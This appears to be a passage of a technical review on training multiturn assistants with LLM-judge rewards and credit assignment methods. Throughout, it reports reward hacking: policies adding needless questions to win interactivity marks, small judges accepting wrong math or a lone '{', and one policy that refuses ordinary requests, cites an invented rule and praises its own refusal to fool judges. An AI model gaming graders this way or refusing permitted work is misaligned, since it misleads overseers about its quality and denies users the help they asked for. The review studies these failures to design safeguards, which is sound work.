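A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in ordinary evaluation, because training reinforces whatever scores well. If the judge overrates some habit, the policy tends to learn it. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

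### What the interactivity prompt rewards

Wu and colleagues give the judge the task, its correct answer, the earlier conversation and the part to grade. The judge writes a short comment on how interactive the assistant was, then gives a score from 1 to 3.

| Mark | Score in the reward | The assistant, according to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Is very engaging, asks all relevant questions and clearly addresses the user's needs |
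| 2 | 0.5 | Is somewhat engaging and asks some relevant questions, with noticeable gaps |
| 1 | 0 | Shows limited engagement and asks few relevant questions, with significant gaps |

The paper rescales the marks to a range from 0 to 1 but doesn't explain how. The middle column follows from its results. The untrained model averaged 0.22 on code, which would be impossible if the marks were just divided by 3, because the lowest possible score would then be 0.33.

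All three descriptions mention questions, but none has the judge lower the mark for a question that wastes the user's time. The only safeguard is the word "relevant", which the judge has to interpret. Even in the prompt's own example of a top mark, a user has asked about the causes of climate change, and the assistant asks whether they want specific examples or a general overview. This is described as a comprehensive answer, although it doesn't name any causes.

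The criterion in the helpfulness prompt is instead whether a response gives the user enough useful information, and this prompt led the judge to prefer the guessed tokenizer function. A judge's ranking can therefore depend heavily on how the developer words the instructions.

### How a needless question can pay

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the penalty rate. A user has fully specified the tokenizer function. In one conversation, the assistant writes it straight away. In the other, it first asks whether the user prefers short or long variable names, the user replies that it doesn't matter, and the assistant writes the same function. The extra exchange adds 200 tokens, which reduce the reward by 0.1 at CollabLLM's rate for code, λ = 0.0005. The judge gives the second assistant a mark one step higher for being more engaging.

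| Conversation | Tests passed | Tokens | Penalty | Judge's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the function | 1 | 700 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| Ask, then write the same function | 1 | 900 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.55 |

Training favors the needless question by 0.4, although the code is identical. The judge has to make this mistake in only one continuation out of five to offset the question's length penalty. For documents, where λ is 0.0001, one in 25 is enough. Once a conversation reaches the cap on the length penalty, the question adds no further penalty.

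With the lead of 0.4, asking would still earn the higher reward even if it lowered the chance of passing the tests by 30 percentage points, perhaps because the user lost patience.

No published experiment on CollabLLM isolates this effect, but its trained model asks for clarification more often than the untrained one when the user's question is already clear. In the CToM experiments, a bonus that led the assistant to ask more questions also lowered its task scores.

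### Why more continuations don't help

Averaging several continuations reduces random error, such as a judge giving 2 one time and 3 the next for much the same conversation. It can't reduce an error that the judge makes every time. In symbols, the average of *n* grades is roughly

average grade = quality + *b* + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*.

The bias, *b*, doesn't depend on *n*. Suppose that two responses are equally good, the judge overrates one of them by 0.2, and single grades have a standard deviation of 0.3. With an unbiased judge, each response would come out ahead half the time. With the biased one, the overrated response wins as follows:

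| Continuations per response | Overrated response ranks higher |
|---|---|
| 3 | 79% |
| 12 | 95% |
| 48 | Over 99.9% |

The extra computation makes the wrong ranking more consistent. A developer who repeats the measurement and gets the same order can conclude that the noise is low, but can't tell from this whether the scores are biased.

### The same rubric in training and testing

CollabLLM improved most on interactivity, by an average of 46.3% over the best baselines. The paper prints only one prompt for scoring interactivity, so the reward and the test apparently used the same criteria. If the model had merely learned to add a question to every response, its interactivity score would have risen in both.

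Wu and colleagues name Claude-3.5-Sonnet as the judge in their tests, but they don't name the model that graded conversations during training. The public code doesn't show which model it was, because verl's documentation leaves the choice of judge to the user. Using a different model for training than for testing would help with quirks peculiar to one judge, but not with a rubric that asks for too many questions, since any competent judge would follow it.

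The gain in interactivity therefore shows that training worked as designed. Scores that don't come from this rubric, such as BLEU and the pass rate for code, are more informative about whether the conversations improved. Accuracy in mathematics is less independent, because the judge scores it and interactivity in response to the same prompt. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the two scores separate, but grading them in separate calls would be safer.

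### What happens when models train against judges

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) saw needless questions and several other tricks appear during training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to write the next line of everyday conversations between two people. Another copy of the same model, acting as the judge, compared each generated line with what the person had really said, giving up to one point for similar meaning and one for including all the information.

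The average reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, and to about 1.8 when the model could reason before writing. Two annotators then compared 100 lines from each model with the human ones, without knowing which was which. The original model won 36.5% of its comparisons, and the two judge-trained models won none.

The trained models wrote long monologues, kept reaffirming what the other person had said, asked unnecessary clarifying questions, repeated recent lines word for word and offered several alternative replies in parentheses. This is partly because the scoring criteria penalize a line for leaving something out but not for adding too much. When the team added filters and a reward for suitable length, the model learned other ways to exploit the scoring. All of these tricks worked less well when the scorer was Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use in training.

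The model in this experiment imitates a person, so its failures don't carry over directly to assistants. A clarifying question that sounds odd between friends may be sensible from an assistant. Still, the judge was given the true answer and had passed a preliminary check. Its scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude's, and Claude's correlated above 0.5 with people's. This is a weak guarantee that the small judge agrees with people, because both correlations could hold even if its scores correlated negatively with theirs.

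#### Larger judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found with school mathematics problems that a larger judge is usually harder to fool. The judges saw each problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, before training and after 150 steps. All the judges in the table are Qwen2.5 models.

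| Policy | Source of the reward | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B judge | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B judge | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | 7B judge | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5B | The correct answer | – | 61% → 65% |

The policy trained with the smallest judge ended up with perfect approval but hardly any correct solutions. Training with the 7-billion-parameter judge did not cause this harm, but it didn't measurably improve the policies either. That judge accepted one solution that was correct until the end, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

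The last row shows that the larger policy could have improved. On a bigger set of 500 problems, training on correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller policy made no clear progress even with correct answers, so its lack of improvement isn't evidence against the 7B judge. A judge's size is also an unreliable guide to how well it judges across model families. Late in training, three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions.

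#### Judges that agree closely with a better judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing a judge that has proved accurate avoids the problem. The standard was a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, which graded responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller judges to reproduce its grades, then used each small judge to train three different policies.

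Judges that graded without reasoning first had an agreement of 0.83 to 0.88 with the standard, where 1 is perfect, but all the policies exploited them. The policies' scores from the training judge climbed towards 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge a checklist for each request raised its agreement to 0.90 but didn't prevent the decline, and neither did a KL penalty, which penalizes a policy for moving too far from the original model.

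Using small judges that reasoned before grading raised the scores from gpt-oss-120b as well, but it didn't solve the problem. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request, insert a line suggesting that its response had ended, praise the refusal as correct, and cite an invented rule that forbade the request. It did this even when the user wanted a short essay about habits for success. The team found the same strategy consistently in the 100 responses they inspected. Adding warnings about this trick to the instructions for gpt-oss-120b didn't help.

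The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each response with another model's, the policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%, while o3 scored 86.8%.

A multiturn-aware reward should partly protect against this trick. A simulated user can complain about a refusal, and if the assistant refuses to write a document, the BLEU score is near zero. But the judge still reads everything the assistant writes, including any text meant for the judge, and no user reacts to the last response in the window.

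### Which weakness a policy finds first

Any judge has flaws, and a developer would like to know which ones matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The team predicted which flaw a policy would exploit from a quantity they call exposure:

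exposure = *N* × *p* × FPR

*N* is the number of responses in each training step, here 256. *p* is the share of those responses that contain the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of responses with the pattern that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is thus the expected number of times per step that the policy gets rewarded for the pattern.

The small policy almost never wrote such strings on its own, so the team added them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. The policy learned to exploit the score in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.9 spread in these runs.

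Needless questions probably have a high exposure from the start, because chat models already ask questions and CollabLLM instructs its judge to reward them. If a tenth of the responses contained a needless question and the judge overrated half of those, the exposure would be 256 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 13. The threshold of 1.9 comes from a reward that is either 0 or 1, so it may not apply to a sum of several parts. Even if it doesn't, the policy already produces needless questions regularly, so training can reinforce them without the policy first having to find them by chance.

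Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group explains why. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share *q*, an accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)).

If the judge accepts only the trick, *q* is 1/8 and the advantage is about 2.5. If it also accepts five honest solutions, *q* is 6/8 and the advantage falls to about 0.5. CollabLLM's coding task resembles the hard case, because most of its programs fail and the judge's grade often breaks the tie.

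Lyu and colleagues also tried blocking one pattern with a rule. In three of four such runs, the policy then exploited the pattern they had predicted it would turn to next. Together with Gandhi and colleagues' experience with filters, this suggests that fixing flaws one at a time mostly changes which flaw the policy exploits.

### What judges can still do well

Developers can't simply drop judges, because no test program can check whether a story is moving or whether an assistant was patient with a confused user, and similarity to a reference text is a poor substitute. Training on judges' grades can also produce gains that people notice. Suh and colleagues' most popular assistant, for example, learned entirely from such grades.

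*CollabBench* uses cooperative games in which an agent and a partner do housework or cook together. At each step, the agent can earn one point for a valid output, one for sending a message, and up to one from a judge that rates how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the agent was, given the partner's personality. The agent also earns a reward for how efficiently the pair completes the task.

In the housework game, the untrained agent and its simulated partner needed 85 steps on average. Training on efficiency alone reduced this to 58, but the agent gradually stopped communicating. With the extra rewards, it kept communicating, and the pair needed 72 steps. Fifteen people then played with all three versions. They rated the one trained with the extra rewards much higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy, and described the one trained on efficiency alone as efficient but cold.

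The comparison doesn't show how much the judge contributed, because the efficiency-only version left out both the judge's score and the fixed reward for sending a message. The paper still calls reward hacking an open problem, because the trained agent's communication and empathy remained imperfect.

Another point in favor of judges is that developers can measure how well they agree with people. *CollabBench* did so for five types of player on five tasks, using rank correlations:

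| Judge | Helpfulness | Trust | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

With so few cases, differences of 0.1 mean little, but the smallest judge's results vary by more than that. It recognized empathy nearly as well as the larger judges but was poor at recognizing help, so a judge that works for one part of a reward may be unsuitable for another.

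Agreement also has to hold on conversations that the developer didn't use to write the judge's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 software projects used to tune its prompt, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the original 15 and their results didn't change, the judge agreed with the labels on only about 41% of the others.

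Even a careful measurement of agreement before training covers only the responses that exist at that point. Liu and colleagues' judges were accurate on ordinary responses, but the policies then learned to write unusual ones. Agreement is therefore worth measuring again on the trained model's conversations.

### How well the safeguards work

#### Checkable outcomes

Replacing the judge with a program wherever possible is the best-supported safeguard. In Wang's experiment, the larger policy improved measurably when the reward was based on the correct answer, but not when it came from a judge. Giving a judge the correct answer is a weaker safeguard, because judges that had it still accepted a lone "{".

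CollabLLM's mathematics task could probably use a program to check answers. Lyu and colleagues used one that extracts the final result from a response and compares it with the correct answer. It matched a manual check on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. Checking a conversation is harder because the program would also have to find the answer among several messages. If that fails, a model trained to compare answers may be the next best choice. One such model, xVerify, has only 0.5 billion parameters, but it almost never accepted any of the 14 tricks the team tried, and no policy exploited it.

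#### A small weight for the judge

None of these experiments tested a limit on the judge's influence, so the case for it rests on arithmetic. Let *v* be the weight on the judge's grade. If a needless question always raises the mark by one step and costs 200 tokens, it stops paying when

0.5*v* < 200λ.

To discourage needless questions, the weight must be below 0.2 for code and below 0.04 for documents, which have a much smaller length penalty. A starting weight of 0.1 would therefore discourage them in coding but not in writing, unless the developer also raised λ. GRPO's rescaling doesn't undo this, because it changes the size of the differences within a group but not the order of the rewards.

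Another way to protect the result is to count the judge's grade only when the task succeeds. A high grade then can't make up for failing code. The rule does little to spare the user needless questions, though, because a policy can still ask one before writing code that works.

#### Several judges

A group of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. Averaging is a fairly weak way to combine their scores. If one of three judges raises its score for the needless question, the average rises by 0.17, more than the 0.1 deducted for the question. With the median or the lowest of the three scores, the gain disappears.

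The evidence on whether judges make different mistakes is mixed. Tricks that worked on a small judge failed on Claude Opus 4.5, but the invented refusal rules worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Using judges from different model families, each with different instructions, seems most promising, but three judges triple the number of gradings. The program could save money by using the extra judges only on a random sample and checking whether the judges increasingly disagree.

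Two other biases depend on how the developer uses the judge. A judge that compares two responses side by side may favor whichever comes first, which a developer can counter by running the comparison again with the order swapped. CollabLLM's judge avoids this bias because it grades one conversation at a time. A judge may also favor text from its own model family. This should matter little during training, because the same policy writes all the candidates, but it can distort a test that compares assistants from different companies.

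#### A different judge for testing

Using new judges for the final test, as Suh and colleagues did on WildBench, can reveal whether a policy has learned one model's quirks. The Arena-Hard result shows that passing such a test isn't enough. The new judge should use a different rubric as well as a different model. For an assistant that asks questions, the rubric could have the judge mark each question as necessary or unnecessary and subtract the unnecessary ones from the score, which the interactivity prompt doesn't do.

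#### Reading the conversations

In the two clearest cases of reward hacking, people found problems that the judges' scores had not revealed. Liu and colleagues' policy earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b and on the creative-writing benchmark, and the team discovered how by reading its responses. Two annotators were enough to show that Gandhi and colleagues' models had become worse.

If a trick appears in 5% of conversations, reading 60 random ones gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reading the highest-scoring conversations usually reveals it sooner. The reading has to continue throughout training because tricks can appear late. In Liu and colleagues' runs, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose only slowly until step 700 to 1,000, when the policies had apparently learned the trick.

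A developer can also test for needless questions before training starts. The developer takes about a hundred finished conversations, inserts a question the user has already answered into each, adds a short reply, and has the judge grade both versions. If the weighted grade rises by more than the penalty for the extra tokens, the policy will probably learn to ask such questions. Changing the rubric then takes far fewer resources than retraining the model.

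## Training on the reward, and other ways to credit a turn

Wu and colleagues train on multiturn-aware rewards in two stages. They first rank responses written by GPT-4o and train Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting dataset. The trained model then writes its own responses, and they continue training it on fresh rewards. Both stages need many sampled continuations. Several other methods are designed to estimate a single turn's contribution with less compute or less noise.

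### Building a dataset from ranked responses

The program builds each training conversation one turn at a time:

1. The user simulator writes the opening message.
2. GPT-4o writes several responses to the conversation so far.
3. The program samples continuations of each response and averages their grades.
4. It saves the best response as "chosen" and a lower-ranked one as "rejected".
5. It adds the chosen response to the conversation, together with the user's reply from one of the continuations it has already sampled.
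6. It returns to step 2 until the conversation ends.

In the tokenizer example, the questions would become the chosen response, the guessed function would become the rejected one, and the simulated user's answers would become the next message. The paper doesn't specify which continuation supplies that message. Picking one at random is safer than taking the highest-scoring one, because always taking the highest-scoring one would fill the dataset with unusually helpful users.

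SFT uses the finished conversation, in which every assistant message is a winner. DPO uses the pair saved at each turn.

| Task | Conversations | Turns | Reward, chosen | Reward, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 500 | 2,303 | 0.312 ± 0.104 | 0.246 ± 0.113 |
| Code | 500 | 2,627 | 0.494 ± 0.621 | 0.207 ± 0.763 |
| Mathematics | 500 | 2,527 | 0.863 ± 0.524 | 0.547 ± 0.502 |

The ± figures are standard deviations, and the rewards for chosen and rejected responses overlap heavily. If the rewards were normally distributed, a chosen response from one random turn would outscore a rejected response from another only about 61% of the time in coding, and about 67% of the time in documents and mathematics.

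Much of this overlap probably comes from the tasks. Almost any response earns a high reward on an easy coding problem and a low one on a very hard problem. The two responses in a pair share the same history and goal, so comparing them cancels out this difference, but selecting responses by a fixed threshold does not. For example, keeping every coding response with a reward above 0.5 would keep about half of the chosen responses and a third of the rejected ones, mostly from easy problems.

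DPO then minimizes this loss for each pair:

−log σ( β × [ log(π(*m*⁺)/π₀(*m*⁺)) − log(π(*m*⁻)/π₀(*m*⁻)) ] )

Here *m*⁺ is the chosen response, *m*⁻ is the rejected one, π is the policy and π₀ is the frozen copy used as the reference. All the probabilities depend on the history. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss holds the policy near the frozen copy. The rewards don't appear in the formula, so a pair with a lead of 0.02, which may be pure sampling noise, counts as much as a pair with a lead of 0.95. Dropping the pairs with the smallest leads is an easy remedy, but it leaves a smaller dataset.

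Every history in the dataset consists of winning responses, so the model never trains on a conversation in which the assistant guessed wrong earlier and has to recover, although such conversations will be common in use. A developer could add some by occasionally continuing from a rejected response.

### Moving to the model's own conversations

Wu and colleagues go through the dataset three times for SFT and eight times for DPO. They use LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They then train the SFT model further with PPO, and the DPO model with online DPO. In both cases the model being trained takes part in the simulation, so the reward reflects what that model can do with the user's answers.

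Online DPO uses the same loss as before, but on pairs of responses the current policy has just generated. PPO and GRPO use the numerical rewards directly, so a large difference in reward affects training more than a small one. GRPO, which Wu and colleagues didn't try, measures that difference relative to the spread of rewards within the group.

The case for training on the model's own conversations is that small differences from the training data build up. Suppose a model trained on fixed histories behaves like the dataset's assistant in 90% of turns. The chance that it does so in all of the first four turns is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so in about a third of conversations the fifth turn follows a history that the training data didn't contain. Wang and colleagues' document experiment fits this explanation, since the assistant trained on fixed histories had much longer conversations than the one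 trained with a fine-tuned simulated user.

Continuations can also become outdated. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RTPO* with agents that search the web to answer questions. One version sampled new continuations from the current policy before each update, while the other reused old ones and applied a statistical correction. On three benchmarks, the version with new continuations answered 64 of 403 questions correctly, compared with 44 for the other. On a fourth benchmark with 2,096 questions, the two were practically tied, at 254 and 261 respectively. The team attributes this to the fourth benchmark needing shorter searches, so less can change between the old policy and the new one.

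Fresh sampling doesn't always improve results enough to justify the extra compute. In Wu and colleagues' simulated tests, online DPO raised the task scores by at most a point over offline DPO. That is a reason to build the fixed dataset first and check how well a model trained on it performs.

### One score for every turn

The simplest alternative is a whole-conversation reward, which needs no extra continuations but is much noisier. Li and colleagues show where the noise comes from by splitting the credit for a response into three parts:

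*R* − μ = [*R* − *Q*(*h*, *m*)] + [*Q*(*h*, *m*) − *V*(*h*)] + [*V*(*h*) − μ]

*R* is the conversation's final reward and μ is its average over all conversations. *V*(*h*) is the expected reward at history *h*, before the assistant responds, and *Q*(*h*, *m*) is the expected reward after it gives response *m*. The first bracket is luck in later turns, the second is what the response contributed, and the third is how well the conversation was already going.

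Suppose half of all conversations succeed. In one conversation, the assistant asks good questions early on, which raises the chance of success to 80% by turn three. It then writes a confusing response that lowers the chance to 70%, but the conversation still succeeds. Every turn gets the sum of these changes as credit, 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training reinforces the confusing response as much as the good questions.

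The third part, which Li and colleagues describe as a bias, adds only noise over many conversations, because *V*(*h*) is the same whichever response the policy picks.

REFUEL, which Gao, Zhan and colleagues presented in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), reduces the noise by branching. It stops a conversation at a random turn, has the policy write two different responses, and continues each to the end. Both branches share a history, so the third part cancels out. REFUEL then adjusts the policy until the change in the two responses' relative probability matches the difference in their final rewards:

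(1/η) × [ log(π(*m*)/π₀(*m*)) − log(π(*m*′)/π₀(*m*′)) ] ≈ *R* − *R*′

Here π₀ is the policy before the update and η sets the size of the step. The left side resembles the bracket in the DPO loss, but the right side is a number instead of a ranking, so a difference of 0.02 moves the policy very little. Wu and colleagues list REFUEL among the methods that only learn from the outcomes of finished conversations, but its paired branches make it more like their own reward than that suggests. The main differences are that REFUEL runs each branch to the end and uses one continuation, while CollabLLM averages three.

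### Finding each turn's share without extra conversations

If something measures the user's progress after every turn, one can divide the credit without any branching. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, do this for emotional-support conversations. After each response, an LLM judge updates three numbers that describe the simulated user's unmet needs: to feel understood, to feel comforted and to feel able to act. Together they give a distance, *d*, from a state in which the user needs nothing more. The immediate reward for turn *t* is the reduction in that distance, and the return adds later reductions at a slight discount:

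*r*ₜ = *d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + 0.95 *r*ₜ₊₁ + 0.95² *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the distance starts at 10 and goes to 11, 6 and 2 after three responses. The first response might be a painful but necessary question. Its immediate reward is −1, but its return is −1 + 4.75 + 3.61 = 7.36. MICA standardizes the returns across four conversations at the same turn number, standardizes the immediate rewards across all turns of all four, and averages the two results.

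The table shows scores on EMPA, a benchmark of long support conversations. Every training method used the same number of conversations.

| Model | Untrained | Whole-conversation GRPO | Immediate reward only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

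The immediate reward alone accounts for between two fifths and three quarters of MICA's lead over whole-conversation training. So measuring each turn matters at least as much as looking ahead, in a setting where the user's state is the whole point of the conversation. The result also held with three different judges in training, and each model's EMPA scores differed by less than three points across them.

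Unlike branching, MICA compares the third turn of one conversation with the third turn of another, even though by then one user may be calm and the other distressed. It also needs a judge call at every turn, and the judge must be able to estimate how far the user still has to go, which is harder for a half-finished program than for distress.

The user's reaction is a signal that takes less compute to obtain. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), from the payments company Ant International, uses it in a method called FACA. The agents handle customer requests with tools, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the customer. With each message, it also writes a private label for what the customer is doing. Confirming, closing the conversation or supplying requested information gives the agent's preceding turn +1. Asking for clarification, objecting or changing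 one's mind gives −1, and a vague reply gives 0. FACA standardizes these scores across conversations at the same turn and adds half of the result to the ordinary whole-conversation credit.

Across nine sets of customer-service tasks, the average success rate was 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one, up from 34.7% and 42.5% with whole-conversation GRPO under otherwise identical conditions. Two sets of telecom tasks account for 97% of the larger model's gain, and the other seven improved by an average of 0.4 points. Customers' reactions are probably more informative in telecom tasks because customers have to carry out steps on their own devices. When marks were assigned at random, the smaller model's telecom gain disappeared, which is good evidence that the content of the reactions matters.

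These marks can reward an assistant for asking unnecessary questions, since any question the user answers earns +1. Zhao and colleagues limit the weight of the marks to 0.5 so that the verified outcome usually dominates, but they acknowledge that this only reduces the risk of reward hacking.

### Restarting the conversation at each turn

RTPO assigns credit to turns in reverse order. It saves one complete run, restores the state before the last turn, samples several alternative responses and updates the policy on their results. It then does the same one turn earlier, letting each new alternative continue to the end under the updated policy, and so on back to the first turn. A response's credit is its final reward minus the average for the alternatives at the same point.

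The reverse order helps because an early response is worth more if the model can use it well later. Once the model has learned to write correct code from a user's answers, asking for those answers leads to correct code more often.

Li and colleagues tested RTPO only on tasks without a user. On eight mathematics and research benchmarks, its average accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 53.7% for GRPO and 37.0% for the untrained model. The paper's headline figure of 21.5% is the difference between the two methods' relative gains over the untrained model. Better credit assignment may explain only a small part of the improvement, because RTPO also trained the model on exactly the text it saw while acting, and the other methods did not. When Li and colleagues removed that difference, RTPO averaged 79.1% on four mathematics benchmarks and the best rival 78.2%. Three of those benchmarks have 40 problems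 or fewer, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

#### NeMo

The method closest to CollabLLM's reward is NeMo, from *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*. It also scores a response by simulating what follows, but its user simulator, MindFlow, keeps a hidden state that isn't in the transcript. This state consists of two numbers for the user's mood and a written description of how the user sees the problem and what they plan to do. To compare four responses fairly, the program has to restore this state before trying each one, because replaying only the text could give each response a user in a different mood.

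MindFlow also rates the user's emotional relief and their progress in thinking about the problem. The reward for a response at turn *t* is the change in each rating over a horizon of *h* turns:

change = rating at turn *t* + *h* − rating at turn *t*

A weighted average then combines the two changes, with weights that depend on how agitated the user is. Most users can use practical advice when they are moderately agitated, and need comfort when they are very tense or very flat. If one rating rises while the other falls, the weights are equal.

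In one of the paper's conversations, the user feels helpless about someone who has stopped going to school and won't leave home. The ratings for comfort and advice both start at 40. They are 43 and 42 after the first response, and 48 and 43 after the second. The initial weights are 0.8 for comfort and 0.2 for advice. With a horizon of one turn, the first response's reward is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. With two turns, it is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0. Some of the increase is due to the second response, so a longer horizon captures more of the first response's effect but also adds noise.

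The team tried horizons of one, two and three turns, and two worked best. This horizon is slightly shorter than CollabLLM's *w* = 2, because NeMo's second turn ends with the user's reaction and contains only one further response.

Training began with SFT. DeepSeek-V3.2 was given the user's hidden needs and rewrote Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses, and the program kept the rewrites that matched those needs. GRPO followed for 80 steps, with four responses per history. The model being trained generated these responses, but the histories came from the untrained model's conversations. The table gives the average of the two ratings at the end of 100 test conversations, first with users like those in training and then with users whose needs shift differently.

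| Version | Familiar users | Different users |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.91 | 51.62 |
| RLVER, an earlier method with a whole-conversation reward | 66.88 | 69.85 |
| SFT only | 73.48 | 71.63 |
| NeMo with equal weights throughout | 74.51 | – |
| NeMo without looking ahead | 75.43 | – |
| NeMo | 79.09 | 73.35 |

The version without looking ahead uses only the change from one turn to the next. It scored 3.66 points below the full method, a convincing gap given that repeated training runs of the full method had a standard deviation of only 0.78. Looking ahead also accounts for most of the gain from reinforcement learning, since GRPO without it added only about 2 points to the SFT model. The responses changed in a plausible way too, because guidance and clarification improved most and their benefits tend to come later. On a scale from 1 to 5, guidance rose from 1.66 to 1.88 and clarification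 from 1.50 to 1.87, while empathy barely changed.

The lead over RLVER is weak evidence about how to assign credit, because SFT alone already beat RLVER by 6.6 points. A fairer comparison gave step-by-step and whole-conversation training the same number of simulated turns. Forty turns can produce four complete ten-turn conversations, whose 40 responses share four scores, or test four responses at each of five points with a horizon of two turns, which gives 20 responses a score of their own. Step-by-step training did better. This supports scoring single responses even when the number of simulated turns is fixed, which Wu and colleagues did not test. However, the paper presents the result in a chart without discussing the size of the lead, and the setting is emotional support, where a user's state can change noticeably within two turns. There would be much less to measure in two turns if the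 task were to write a program that works only after six.

In the last column of the table, where the users are different, reinforcement learning added only 1.7 points to the SFT model, compared with 5.6 with familiar users. About two thirds of the benefit therefore seems to depend on how the training simulator's users behave. NeMo still beat RLVER by 3.8 and 9.6 points on progress in thinking with two simulators that other teams had built, but those comparisons again include the advantage from SFT.

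### Mapping the possible conversations in advance

Live simulation is slow because each training step has to wait for a simulated user. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, run all the simulation at the beginning. Their method, DialogGRPO, applies only to requests with missing information that the assistant can recover by asking.

#### How rarely models ask

VagueBench measures this ability using 4,930 complete requests to a commercial AI assistant, each with two vaguer versions. The complete requests contain an average of 1.4 tasks and 4.6 details. For example, a user asks the assistant to summarize an article in five bullet points with a focus on the economic implications. The first vaguer version replaces "summarize" with "work on" but keeps the details. The second leaves only "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knows the full request and reveals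 a piece of it only when the assistant asks a matching question. The table shows how often each model asked a question before answering.

| Model | Task missing | Most details missing too | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told it may ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
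| Qwen3.5-27B after SFT | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B after DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Newer models exist, but the fifth row suggests that reluctance to ask isn't the only problem. When told that it may ask, Qwen asked slightly more often about complete requests than about those missing only the task. The instruction only made it ask more, while training also helped it recognize when a question was necessary.

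Some of the low rates in the first column are reasonable, since someone who wants five bullet points about an article's economic implications almost certainly wants a summary. Two people judged that at least 96% of these requests called for a question, but they saw the complete request next to the vague one, which makes the missing part look more important. Untrained Qwen's answers also got only moderately worse when the task was missing. Their coverage score, which falls when an answer omits something the user wanted or assumes something they didn't, dropped from 0.58 to 0.49, and to 0.38 when most details were missing as well.

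#### How DialogGRPO assigns credit

For each training request, the program builds a graph of the conversations that could follow. Each point in the graph is the set of facts the assistant has learned so far. GLM-5.1, a large model that is given the missing facts, proposes several questions at each point. The simulated user answers them, and each useful answer leads to a new point.

Different orders of questions can lead to the same set of facts, and the program merges those points, which keeps the graph small enough to build. With six missing facts and one fact per answer, there are 720 possible orders but only 64 sets.

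The reward for a question adds its long-term value to its immediate yield:

reward = *Q* + α × min(*n*, *n*max)

Here *n* is the number of new facts in the answer, with a cap of *n*max so that one very productive question doesn't swamp the others. *Q* is the average, over sampled paths through the rest of the graph, of

final coverage − λ × number of further questions.

A question that yields nothing gets the average *Q* of the questions at that point minus λ, the penalty for one wasted turn. *Q* is effectively a multiturn-aware reward. The program looks up the continuations in the graph, so another sample requires almost no computation.

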